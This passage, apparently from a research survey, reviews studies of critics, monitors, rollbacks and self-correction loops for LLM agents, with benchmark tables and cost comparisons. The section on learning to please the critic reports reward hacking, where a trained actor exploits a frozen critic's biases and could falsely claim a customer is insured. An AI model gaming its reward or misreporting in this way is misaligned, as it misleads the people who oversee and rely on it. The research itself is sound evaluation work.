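The monitor improved all 12 results by 1.0 to 25.9 points, with an average gain of 7.8. But intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points. Removing the budget reduced the monitor's gain in nine of the 12 cases. The training target mattered too. Gemma scored only 69.3 percent on AppWorld when a monitor trained to predict failure rolled back finished runs, hardly more than with no intervention.

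Some of the gain comes from getting a second try. Li and colleagues also rewound runs to the same steps and let the agent continue with no message. Subtracting the gain from these reruns reduced the benefit of rolling back finished ALFWorld runs from 25.9 points to 17.3 for Qwen, and from 10.7 to 5.0 for Gemma. For Qwen on AppWorld, the message sent during the run added nothing.

These results partly answer Vasudev and colleagues. Gemma succeeded on almost three-quarters of the ALFWorld tasks without intervention and still gained 8 to 11 points with it, so intervention can help an agent that usually succeeds. Li and colleagues changed both sides of the formula by limiting disruption and giving concrete advice at steps where advice had worked before. But the two studies used different models, so nobody knows whether the same limits would protect an agent as easily disrupted as MiniMax.

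Before using the method, a developer also has to replay the agent from every step of many runs, and repeat this for each new agent and type of task. That is possible in a simulator but not with an airline's real customers. The uncertainty measures require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Making false alarms cheaper

Another way to reduce disruption is to preserve a good run's work when it is interrupted. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. A small monitor reads the agent's recent steps and raises an alarm if the run looks likely to fail. The harness then stops the run and starts a new one with the same model and no memory of the old conversation. The new agent can inspect, apply or ignore the old run's code changes.

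With Qwen3.6-27B, the alarm threshold was set to allow interrupting about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The reported rates imply that the alarm stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued 23 of the runs that would have failed and lost 22 that would have succeeded. Restarting with the old changes available rescued 33 and lost seven, raising the success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent.

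The formula shows how differently these interventions work, even though the two kinds of restart used the same alarm:

| Intervention | *p* (%) | *r* (%) | *d* (%) | Break-even *p* (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, ALFWorld pilot | 89 | 12 | 56 | 82 | +4.7 |
| Intervention, one HotPotQA run | 42 | 17 | 19 | 53 | −4.0 |
| Restart from nothing, coding | 33 | 14 | 7 | 32 | +0.2 |
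| Restart with old changes, coding | 33 | 20 | 2 | 10 | +5.2 |

The better restart used 43.8 percent more tokens than running the agent without control, while restarting from scratch used 18.2 percent more. Some of the extra tokens are used because the harness lets the agent finish its current edits before stopping the run. When the harness stopped runs immediately, it lost 18.8 percent of the falsely flagged runs instead of 8.8 percent.

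Wang and colleagues also tried written feedback from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. It raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2 to 52.4 percent but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 63.4 percent. A developer who tests feedback on a weak agent should therefore test it again after upgrading the agent.

### Asking a stronger model

An agent's own uncertainty can also trigger an override. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) had a small model propose each action and measured the probability the model assigned to the words it generated. If the probability was too low, the harness discarded the action and ran a larger model's choice instead.

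On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B with help from Qwen3-480B succeeded 79.0 percent of the time, compared with 79.3 percent for the larger model alone. The larger model made about 15 percent of the decisions, and the total cost was $15.39 instead of $52.44. Deferring to the larger model at random steps gave a success rate of 76.0 percent, so most of the benefit may come from involving it at all. On a grid puzzle, Qwen3-80B with help from GPT-5.2 reached 95 percent, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5.2 alone.

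High uncertainty doesn't always mean help is worthwhile. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) found that the relation between uncertainty and the value of extra computation can reverse between tasks and between models. On a fact-checking test with Qwen3-4B, a method that assumed the wrong direction used 16 times as much computation as the plain agent and lowered the success rate from 37.0 to 32.2 percent.

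### Calling the critic only when the actor is undecided

Deferral can save money when the helper is an expensive model. A critic of the same size also costs money if it reads every step. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, therefore call the critic only when the actor is undecided. In their system, SAG, the actor gives a probability to every action that the environment allows. The harness computes

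S = H + 1[m < δ]

Here H is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 (all the probability on one action) and 1 (all actions equally likely). The second term is 1 if the margin *m* between the two most likely actions is below a limit δ, and 0 otherwise. If S is above a threshold, the harness calls the critic and runs the critic's action. Otherwise it runs the actor's most likely action.

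Park and colleagues tested this on 134 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic. They also trained the actor on its own successful runs during the experiment.

| When the harness calls the critic | Tasks completed (%) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33.0 | 50,000 |
| When the actor is undecided | 78.3 | 56,000 |
| At every step | 62.0 | 282,000 |

Calling the critic at every step used five times as many tokens and completed fewer tasks, much as a higher limit on critic calls lowered the score in ScienceWorld. The selective critic's success also depends on training, because the actor learned from runs that the critic had helped to complete. As the actor learned, the average number of critic calls per task fell from 2.85 to 1.10. A different system with a critic at every step reached 74.2 percent with the same training but used 341,000 tokens per task, so the selective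 critic's clearest advantage over it is that it uses fewer tokens.

The theory behind SAG leaves out disruption. Park and colleagues approximate the benefit of a critique as ρ·γ·P(error), where ρ is the chance that the critic fixes a wrong action and γ is the value of a fix. By this estimate, an extra critique can waste tokens but can never lower the success rate, whereas calling the critic at every step lowered it by 16 points. If σ is the chance that the critic spoils a right action, and a spoiled action costs as much as a fix gains, the benefit becomes

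γ[ρ·P(error) − σ·(1 − P(error))]

This has the same form as the change in success rate, and the critic should step in only if P(error) is above σ/(ρ + σ). The actor's uncertainty about its next action is a rough proxy for P(error), but it fails when the actor is confidently wrong. If the airline's agent wrongly treats gold members as always able to cancel, it will give the cancellation a probability near 1, and the harness will run the refund without calling the critic.

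## Training the actor or the critic

If an actor wrongly assumes that gold members can always cancel, a critique can correct it only within the current context. When the next gold member writes in, the harness starts a new context with the same weights, and the actor is as likely as before to make a forbidden cancellation. Training changes the weights, so the actor can behave differently without a critic present.

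Storing critiques is cheaper than training. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic given the right answers commented on a model's answers to practice questions. At test time, the harness showed the model the critiques from the five most similar questions and a summary of all the critiques. Across six models and seven datasets, accuracy was on average 8.1 points higher than with no memory, and 4.6 points higher than when the model saw similar questions with only their answers. But the critiques work only while the harness supplies them, and the model can still fail to follow them.

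### The critic that never acts

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The critic is a second network that estimates V(c), the reward to expect from context *c*. It never proposes an action, and the actor never reads its output. Its estimate enters only the update to the actor's weights θ:

∇J(θ) = E[A · ∇ log π_θ(a | c)], with A = r − V(c)

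J is the average reward, and ∇ log π_θ(a | c) is the change in the weights that makes action *a* more likely. The advantage A is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Training makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change grows with the size of A.

Take an actor with a single weight *x* that cancels the gold member's booking with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At *x* = 2.197, this is 0.90. The reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for cancelling, so a correct critic expects 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, one attempt has these effects:

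- If the actor cancels, A = 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and the gradient is 0.1. The weight changes by −0.01, and the chance of cancelling falls to 0.899.
- If the actor refuses, A = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the gradient is −0.9. The weight changes by −0.81, and the chance of cancelling falls to 0.80.

The average change is 0.9 × (−0.01) + 0.1 × (−0.81) = −0.09. It would still be −0.09 if the critic's estimate were 0.5, or if there were no critic and A were the reward. The estimate doesn't depend on the action, so its errors cancel out on average, and it affects only how much the updates vary.

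The critic requires a lot of computing resources because it is often as large as the actor. Many recent systems therefore use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why* as a critic-free way to train with fewer resources. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

A language critic's verdicts can enter the same formula. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) adds a term to the advantage of each step that the critic has judged:

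A_t ← A_t + λu_t

Here u_t is positive when the critique of a step is favourable and negative when it is unfavourable, and λ scales its effect. If λu_t is −0.5 for the cancellation above, the cancellation's advantage goes from −0.1 to −0.6, and the update is six times as large. Unlike V(c), λu_t depends on the action, so a mistaken critique pushes the actor in the wrong direction.

### Training on critiques

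A critique can also serve as training text. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested this on WebShop and on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench:

1. A student model works through each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, judges every step. It can see reference solutions and grading criteria that the student never sees. For each wrong step, it writes a short critique in the first person and the action the student should have taken.
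3. The student trains on each wrong step with the mistake still in its context, followed by a fixed message that flags it. The target is the critique and then the corrected action.
4. The student also trains on its own right steps, at a tenth of the weight.
5. At test time, the student works alone, with no expert and no flags.

For the refund, the target might be "I cancelled a booking that doesn't qualify", followed by a message to the customer explaining the refusal.

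The table gives success rates averaged over four students, one of which was Gemma 4 31B itself.

| Training target after a wrong step | Airline and retail (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| Corrected action, mistake removed from context | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Corrected action, mistake kept in context | 52.7 | 52.2 |
| Critique, mistake kept in context | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1 | 62.0 |

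All the trained versions used the same runs and the same expert annotations, so extra data can't explain the differences. Training on the critique alone beat training on the corrected action alone in all eight pairings of student and benchmark, by 5.0 points on average. The gap was 17.7 points for one small model on WebShop, and without that result the average is about 3.1.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of what the critiques say. A critique is usually longer than an action, and every token counts in training, so critiques also give wrong steps more weight relative to right ones. That balance affects performance. When Zeng and colleagues raised the weight of right steps from 0.1 to 0.5, success fell by 7.2 points for one student and 5.6 for another. They didn't train on critiques shuffled between steps, which would have helped to separate the effect of content from that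 of length.

The expert's extra information mattered more than detailed instructions on how to criticise. When the expert lacked the reference solutions and criteria, students trained on its critiques scored 7.5 points lower on average. Two of the three students in this test did worse than they had with bare corrections from an informed expert. The 31-billion-parameter model improved from its own critiques by 4.3 points on the airline and retail tasks and 7.9 on WebShop, but this also depended on having the answers while it criticised.

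Imitating the expert's own runs was less reliable. On WebShop, the three smaller students scored 15 to 19 percent after this training, lower than before it, because they kept searching and never bought anything. The expert's runs contain few of the situations that a weaker student encounters.

Training on critiques raised the three smaller students' success rate on the airline and retail tasks from 38.2 to 53.0 percent when they worked alone. This was less than the 72.0 percent that untrained versions reached when the expert corrected flagged actions during the run. The live expert had the reference solutions, so a critic without them would probably do worse. *CAST* (2026) trains an actor on successful runs that include a critic's comments, so the actor can work with or without the critic.

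### Learning to judge before learning to act

An actor can also practise the critic's job itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, start from recorded expert runs:

1. At each step of an expert run, the untrained model proposes an action of its own. The pair is dropped if the two actions match.
2. The model sees both actions in random order, reasons about them and picks one.
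3. It earns a reward of 1 for the expert's action and, in most of the environments, 0.1 for any other valid action. A badly formatted answer costs 0.5.
4. GRPO updates the model from groups of eight such answers.
5. The model then trains to imitate the expert's actions and, optionally, by reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. At test time, it acts directly, with no pairs to compare.

Suppose six of the eight answers pick the expert's action and earn a reward of 1, while the other two pick the alternative and earn 0.1. The average reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.39, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.775)/0.39 ≈ 0.58 and each wrong answer gets (0.1 − 0.775)/0.39 ≈ −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

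The results below are for Qwen3-8B. Each stage lasted three passes through its data.

| Training stages | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | ScienceWorld (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation, then more imitation | 84.8 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| Judging, then imitation | 89.8 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 94.3 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| Imitation, then twice the reinforcement | 90.0 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
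| Judging, imitation, reinforcement | 96.2 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The longer runs of imitation and reinforcement show that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, although the runs were matched on passes through the data, not on computation. A judging pass takes more computation than an imitation pass because the model writes eight answers to every pair.

Other controls kept the pairs but changed how the model learned from them. Direct preference optimisation came close, scoring 93.6, 41.4 and 33.6 after the same later stages. It raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the alternative, with no reasoning or reward. Much of the benefit on WebShop and ScienceWorld may therefore come from training on paired good and bad actions. Keeping the reward but removing the instruction to reason gave 94.5, 38.5 and 28.1, no better overall than leaving out the judging stage.

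A model can learn to judge actions well and still fail many tasks. After the judging stage alone, the model picked the expert's action in 86.5 percent of new ALFWorld pairs, up from 45.0 percent, but completed only 62.1 percent of the tasks. Training also made it harder to mislead. When Liu and colleagues inserted a false argument for the worse action into its reasoning, it chose that action 28.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.8 percent before training. Because the argument was presented as the model's own reasoning, the result may not apply to a critic's message.

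The method assumes that the expert's action is always better than the model's. If the model proposes an equally good action, training still teaches it to prefer the expert's.

### Training an advisor on what happens next

When developers can't change the actor's weights, they can train the critic instead. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), a critic with 4 billion parameters learns to advise a frozen actor:

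1. The actor works on a task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic writes 16 different pieces of advice for that point.
3. The harness restores the same point 16 times, adds one piece of advice each time and lets the actor finish.
4. Advice earns 1 if the actor succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. The critic's weights change in favour of advice that did better than the group's average.

The actor can still ignore the critique, but training now covers every step from the critic's text to the result. Correct advice that the actor ignores earns the critic no more reward than giving no advice, so training favors advice that this particular actor will follow. At test time, the actor chooses when to call the critic, up to three times per task.

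The actor in the first tests was Qwen3-4B. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining several facts, here from 20 supplied passages.

| Critic | MuSiQue (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, prompted only | 29.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on outcomes | 46.9 | 49.7 |

The trained critic started from the same weights as the prompted Qwen3-4B, so the difference between them comes from training. That difference could still reflect familiarity with the tasks more than skill at criticism, because each critic trained on the kind of task in its column.

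Tests on other tasks support a smaller general benefit. A critic trained on MuSiQue questions with Wikipedia search raised a 27-billion-parameter actor's success on 40 retail tasks from 50.3 to 58.1 percent, and on 20 airline tasks from 74.4 to 78.1 percent. In one retail case, a customer wanted a new delivery address and a different watch. The trained critic advised changing the address first. When the actor followed a prompted critic instead, it changed the watch first, which locked the address. But the critic trained on supplied passages lowered the same actor's score on a set of hard web-search questions from 48.8 to 44.5 percent.

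Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the actor directly on MuSiQue, then tried critics on top of it:

| Actor | Critic | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained with the original actor | 46.9 |
| Trained | None | 49.7 |
| Trained | Trained with the original actor | 51.7 |
| Trained | Trained with the trained actor | 63.6 |

Training the actor worked slightly better than advising it, and needs no second model at run time. The old critic added only two points to the new actor, while a critic trained with the new actor added almost 14. A developer who upgrades the actor may therefore need to retrain the critic. The last row also includes far more training in total, though the actor had stopped improving before the critic's training began.

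Rewarding a critic for outcomes can turn it into a second actor. On mathematics problems, the critic began to write out whole solutions after a few hundred training steps. If the actor reliably copies a correct solution, the critic receives a reward of 1 every time, and a hint that leaves the actor room for error can't earn more. This is harder in tasks that require new information from the environment, because the critic can't write out a solution that depends on information it doesn't have.

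### Late lessons and wrong lessons

Training comes too late for the current run, because the airline will have refunded the gold member before a critique changes the actor's weights. An airline also can't rewind live bookings to train an advisor. Training changes only the probability of each action. If it cut the chance of a forbidden cancellation from 90 percent to 1 percent, 10,000 requests for one would still produce about 100 refunds, unless a gate stopped them.

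Mistakes in the critic also get into the weights. Suppose that in the one-weight example, a critic supplies the reward and gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, at random. The average update becomes

−0.09 × (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is −0.072, so the actor learns a fifth more slowly but in the right direction. A critic that always approves refunds for gold members has ε = 1 for those customers, and the update becomes +0.09. Random errors mostly slow learning, while consistent errors teach the actor the wrong rule. Showing the critic the right answer only partly protects against this. Hassell and colleagues found that their critics sometimes kept a mistaken view even after seeing the correct answer, so they made each critic restate that answer before explaining it.

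### Learning to please the critic

A critic that correctly judges almost every answer it has seen can still be a bad reward signal, because training pushes the actor toward answers the critic overrates. For example, if the critic reads only the actor's summaries, the actor could learn to write in every summary that the customer is insured, whether or not that is true.

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A program checked the model's answers while a critic learned to predict whether the model would succeed. The researchers then froze the critic and used its score as the only reward. The final version of the critic ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 96 percent of the time, but it gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct.

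When an early version of the system trained on the raw score, the actor's answers became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average score went from 0.19 to 0.70 above the true success rate. Accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points over the same steps, and by 32 points after 230 steps. A later pair of actor and critic showed the same tendency, with answers 35 percent shorter after 87 steps.

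Correcting the score for length did not prevent accuracy from eventually falling. With the strongest correction tested, accuracy on one mathematics competition rose from 21.2 to 29.2 percent, then fell to 16.2 percent as the answers grew longer. By the end, a typical answer stated its result about 68 times.

Training became stable when Li and colleagues also turned the score into a yes-or-no reward:

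reward = 1 if v − b(ℓ) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here *v* is the critic's score, b(ℓ) is the correction for an answer of length ℓ, and τ is a fixed threshold. Once an answer is above the threshold, raising its score further adds no reward. After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1 percent on four tests, compared with 41.8 percent when trained with the answer-checking program. Both runs started from 40.0 percent, so even the answer-checking program added only 1.8 points.

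*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training models on machine-learning research tasks with a frozen critic as the only source of reward. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way outscored one trained on real test results in all three reported groups of tasks. In one group, however, training on real test results lowered the model's score from 41.3 to 33.1, so the scores may be noisy.

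Even with the yes-or-no reward, the actor in *Unlocking the Critic* gradually came to produce more answers that the critic wrongly approved. The share of answers that earned a reward began at most one percentage point above the true success rate and ended about five points above it. When the checking program scored a random half of the answers, the gap on the half the critic scored was 2.6 points.

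## Whether critique loops beat simpler uses of the same computation

A critique loop calls the model several times on one task, and extra calls can raise the success rate without any criticism. For example, the harness could collect nine answers to the same question and return the most common one. The early studies mostly compared critique loops with a single attempt, and a gain over a single attempt doesn't show that the critic helped.

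### Two results from 2023

The best-known result for a critique loop is Reflexion's 91 percent on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Shinn and colleagues compared it with 80.1 percent for a single attempt by GPT-4. In the loop, the model wrote up to six tests, and the harness ran each draft against them. If a test failed, the model wrote a reflection and a new draft. The loop therefore had several attempts and the results of running the code, while the baseline had neither.

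On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the same loop scored 77.1 percent, below the 80.1 percent for a single attempt. The model's own tests were worse there. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the loop on 50 hard programming exercises translated into Rust. A single attempt solved 60 percent, and the full loop solved 68 percent. With tests but no written reflection, the loop solved 60 percent. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52 percent, because it had no signal to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. Both parts seem to matter, though each eight-point difference is only four exercises.

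Self-Refine reports an average gain of about 20 points across seven tasks, compared with a single draft. The loop's only feedback was the same model's comments. The gain depends heavily on how the output is scored. The reported gains average about 26 points on the four tasks judged by people or GPT-4 but about nine on the three with an automatic measure, and on mathematics they never exceed 0.2.

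The largest gain, 49.2 points, is for GPT-4's replies in a conversation. It is the difference between the refined reply's win rate of 74.6 percent and the first draft's 25.4 percent. This shows a clear preference for the refined replies, but it doesn't mean 49 more correct answers in a hundred.

Madaan and colleagues ran two better controls. In the first, ChatGPT's initial drafts sped up 23.9 percent of the slow programs. Revision raised that to 24.8 percent without feedback and 27.5 percent with it, so most of the small gain came from the feedback. In the second, people preferred the refined output to all four independent drafts. However, three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, compared with four for the drafts.

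### Reconsidering without new information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the harness behind some earlier results had given the model hidden help by comparing each answer with the correct one and stopping the loop as soon as they matched. The researchers repeated this design, then removed the correct answers, so the model had to review its answer and decide for itself whether to keep it, for two rounds.

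| Model | Test | One answer (%) | Correct answer stops the loop (%) | No outside information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
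| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sound relevant, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards them.

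Stopping on the correct answer sets the disruption rate to zero, because the model never reconsiders an answer that is already right. Random guessing would also score well under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options, so if GPT-3.5 had guessed twice among the options it hadn't yet tried, it would have fixed half of its errors on average and scored 75.8 + 24.2/2 = 87.9 percent, nearly the 89.7 percent in the table.

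The losses varied by model. Llama-2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5 percent on grade-school mathematics, but GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model in the study, fell only from 91.5 to 90.0. With a different review prompt, GPT-4 Turbo ended within half a point of its first answers on both tests, a difference of one question out of 200. The study is therefore good evidence that reconsidering didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that it necessarily does harm.

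Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of Self-Refine's largest gains. The task was to write sentences that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, while the feedback did. Madaan and colleagues had reported that refining raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44 to 67 percent. Once the first prompt asked for every concept, the first draft covered 81.8 percent, and refining lowered coverage to 75.1 percent. Without this task, Self-Refine's gains on the automatically scored tasks average about 3.5 points.

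### Voting and retrying

Majority voting is the usual baseline for questions with a short answer. The harness draws several independent answers and returns the most common one, with no critic involved. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability *q*, three votes give the right answer with probability

3q² − 2q³

For *q* = 0.7, this is 0.78. For *q* = 0.4, it is 0.35, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong even less accurate. When there are many possible wrong answers, as in mathematics, the right one can win with well under half of the votes.

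Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. On grade-school mathematics, a single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. A debate with nine responses raised accuracy to 83.0 percent, but a vote over nine independent responses raised it to 88.2 percent.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made the comparison stricter by counting every token that a method generates, including its critiques. For a loop that uses *c* tokens per question on average, the gain is

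Δ = A_loop − A_vote(c)

where A_vote(c) is the accuracy of voting with the same number of tokens. Mirzaei tested seven methods on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, using small Qwen2.5 models. The results below are for the largest, with 7 billion parameters. The "forced" version of Reflexion always runs all three rounds.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Voting at equal cost (%) | Competition mathematics (%) | Voting at equal cost (%) |
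|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 88.7 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Self-Refine | 88.7 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Reflexion, forced | 87.3 | 92.9 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
| Eight answers, model picks one | 90.7 | 93.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons across the three model sizes. In five of its six tests, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. *ReFlect* found much the same on a wider range of tasks.

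The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only two of the 36 differences remain statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Mirzaei also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which hurts a single long answer more than a vote. On the competition problems that every method finished, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

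Having the model pick one of eight answers was less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same eight, but the gap shrank with model size. The smallest model lost 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks, while the largest lost 2.0 and 1.3, mostly because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When the pick and the majority differed and exactly one was right, the model's pick was right in only 20 percent of cases on GSM8K and 33 percent on the competition problems. There were few such cases, and none of these results come from a critic trained to judge answers.

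When a program can check the result, an even simpler baseline is to retry until something passes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reran Reflexion and two more elaborate agents on HumanEval and compared them with a baseline that wrote no critiques. The baseline called the model again whenever its code failed the exercise's example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the best agent's, and Reflexion cost over 50 percent more than the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks, since HumanEval was already easy for GPT-4.

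### Models that revise as they think

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and these chains often contain checks and revisions. The actor and critic then share one stream of text, with no harness between them. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the checks contribute in eight reasoning models. They had another model mark every possible answer in the chain and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

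On five sets of mathematics problems, over 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The gain is small, but the models of 2023 lost accuracy when they reconsidered. The figure may also understate the value of self-criticism, because it leaves out slips that a model catches before it reaches any answer. Cutting the reflections short saved 24.5 percent of the tokens and lost up to 2.9 points. Kang and colleagues didn't compare reflection with voting using the same number of tokens, so it remains unknown which is the better use of them.

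Reflection was more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two older models on chains cut off after either the first or the sixth possible answer, with the same total number of training tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer chains. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

Other studies disagree about how useful the live corrections are:

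- *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the reasoning model QwQ, when it checked its work after answering, repaired none of its wrong answers and spoiled three right ones.
- *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking helped on arithmetic with altered rules and hurt on factual questions. By default, the models backtracked too little on the arithmetic and too much on the facts.
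- *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states instead of text. They changed their answer on 32 percent of questions, and their accuracy was 34 percent higher on those questions than on the rest. The study credits the revisions, but the two groups contain different questions, so some of the difference could have another cause. In 52 percent of the changes, the new answer was correct.

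The difference between arithmetic and facts is consistent with the results on challenged answers, where more room to reason helped on problems a model could work out.

A harness can also force a model to keep thinking. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the model's end-of-thinking marker and adds the word "Wait". Accuracy rose with the amount of thinking, at least up to a point.

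### Agents with more time

In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the harness replaced its ending with an instruction to continue. Accuracy usually rose for a while and then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. Agents often solved a task with a small budget and failed it with a larger one. Each budget started a fresh run, so part of this is luck, but Li and colleagues also blame the growing history for interfering with answers the agent had already got right.

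Adding independent runs made it more likely that at least one would succeed, but the agents often failed to identify a successful run. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that parallel runs improved its agents' performance and that the value of revision depended on knowing when to revise.

More rounds of a critique loop don't reliably help either. In *Agent4RE* (2026), where agents write software requirements, four large models settled after about 2.5 rounds. A small model sometimes took seven, and the extra rounds didn't improve its results.

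The best early evidence for written reflection comes from the household tasks in ALFWorld. Shinn and colleagues gave their baseline the same chances to retry as Reflexion, triggered by the same hand-written rule, but without reflections. After 12 attempts, Reflexion had completed 130 of 134 tasks, and its reported advantage over the baseline was 22 points. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Its most common error was acting as if it held an object when it didn't, which a note about the failed attempt could correct.

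On the shopping site WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped testing the same loop after four attempts at 100 tasks because it showed no sign of improvement. The reflections weren't helpful, and success required more varied searches than the agent tried. Both experiments used models that are now very old. *From Uncertainty to Action* found that newer models still gain on ALFWorld and WebShop when the advice is good and well timed, though a plain second try accounted for part of the gains on ALFWorld. On real software bugs, feedback from Claude Sonnet 4 helped a weaker agent but hurt a stronger one.

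### What a fair test needs

A test that isolates the critic's contribution needs five things:

- Equal cost. The baseline gets as many tokens or calls as the loop. Input should count too, because a critic has to reread the work. When Mirzaei added input tokens, the deficit from letting a 3-billion-parameter model pick its own best answer on the competition problems grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.
- The same outside feedback. If the loop learns that a test failed, so does the baseline. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) includes an agent of this kind, which learns that its answer was wrong and tries again with no reflection.
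- The same loop without the critique. The agent gets the same extra attempts but no comments on the earlier ones.
- The critic with its authority switched off. The actor receives the same critique, but the harness ignores the verdict. The difference between this and the full loop is what control authority adds.
- A count of repaired and spoiled tasks. A net gain of zero could mean that the critic did nothing, or that it repaired ten tasks and ruined ten others.

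It also helps to record how often the critic acted. In Mirzaei's tests, the original version of Reflexion retried only if the model judged its own answer wrong, and the smallest model never did. The loop therefore gave one answer per question, and its score of 74.0 percent on GSM8K looked good for the amount of computation it used. Someone who saw only the accuracy would have credited the score to reflection, even though none took place.

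"Partly" in the table means that a study met the condition in only some of its tests, or only approximately.

| Study | Equal cost | Same outside feedback | Loop without critique | Authority switched off | Repaired and spoiled counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues, code | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Shinn and colleagues, household tasks | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Madaan and colleagues | No | None used | Partly | No | No |
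| Huang and colleagues, reconsidering | No | None used | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, debate | Yes | None used | Yes | No | No |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Cost reported | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mirzaei | Yes | None used | Yes | Partly | No |
| Park and Choi | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| *The Intervention Paradox* | No | None used | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| *From Uncertainty to Action* | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |

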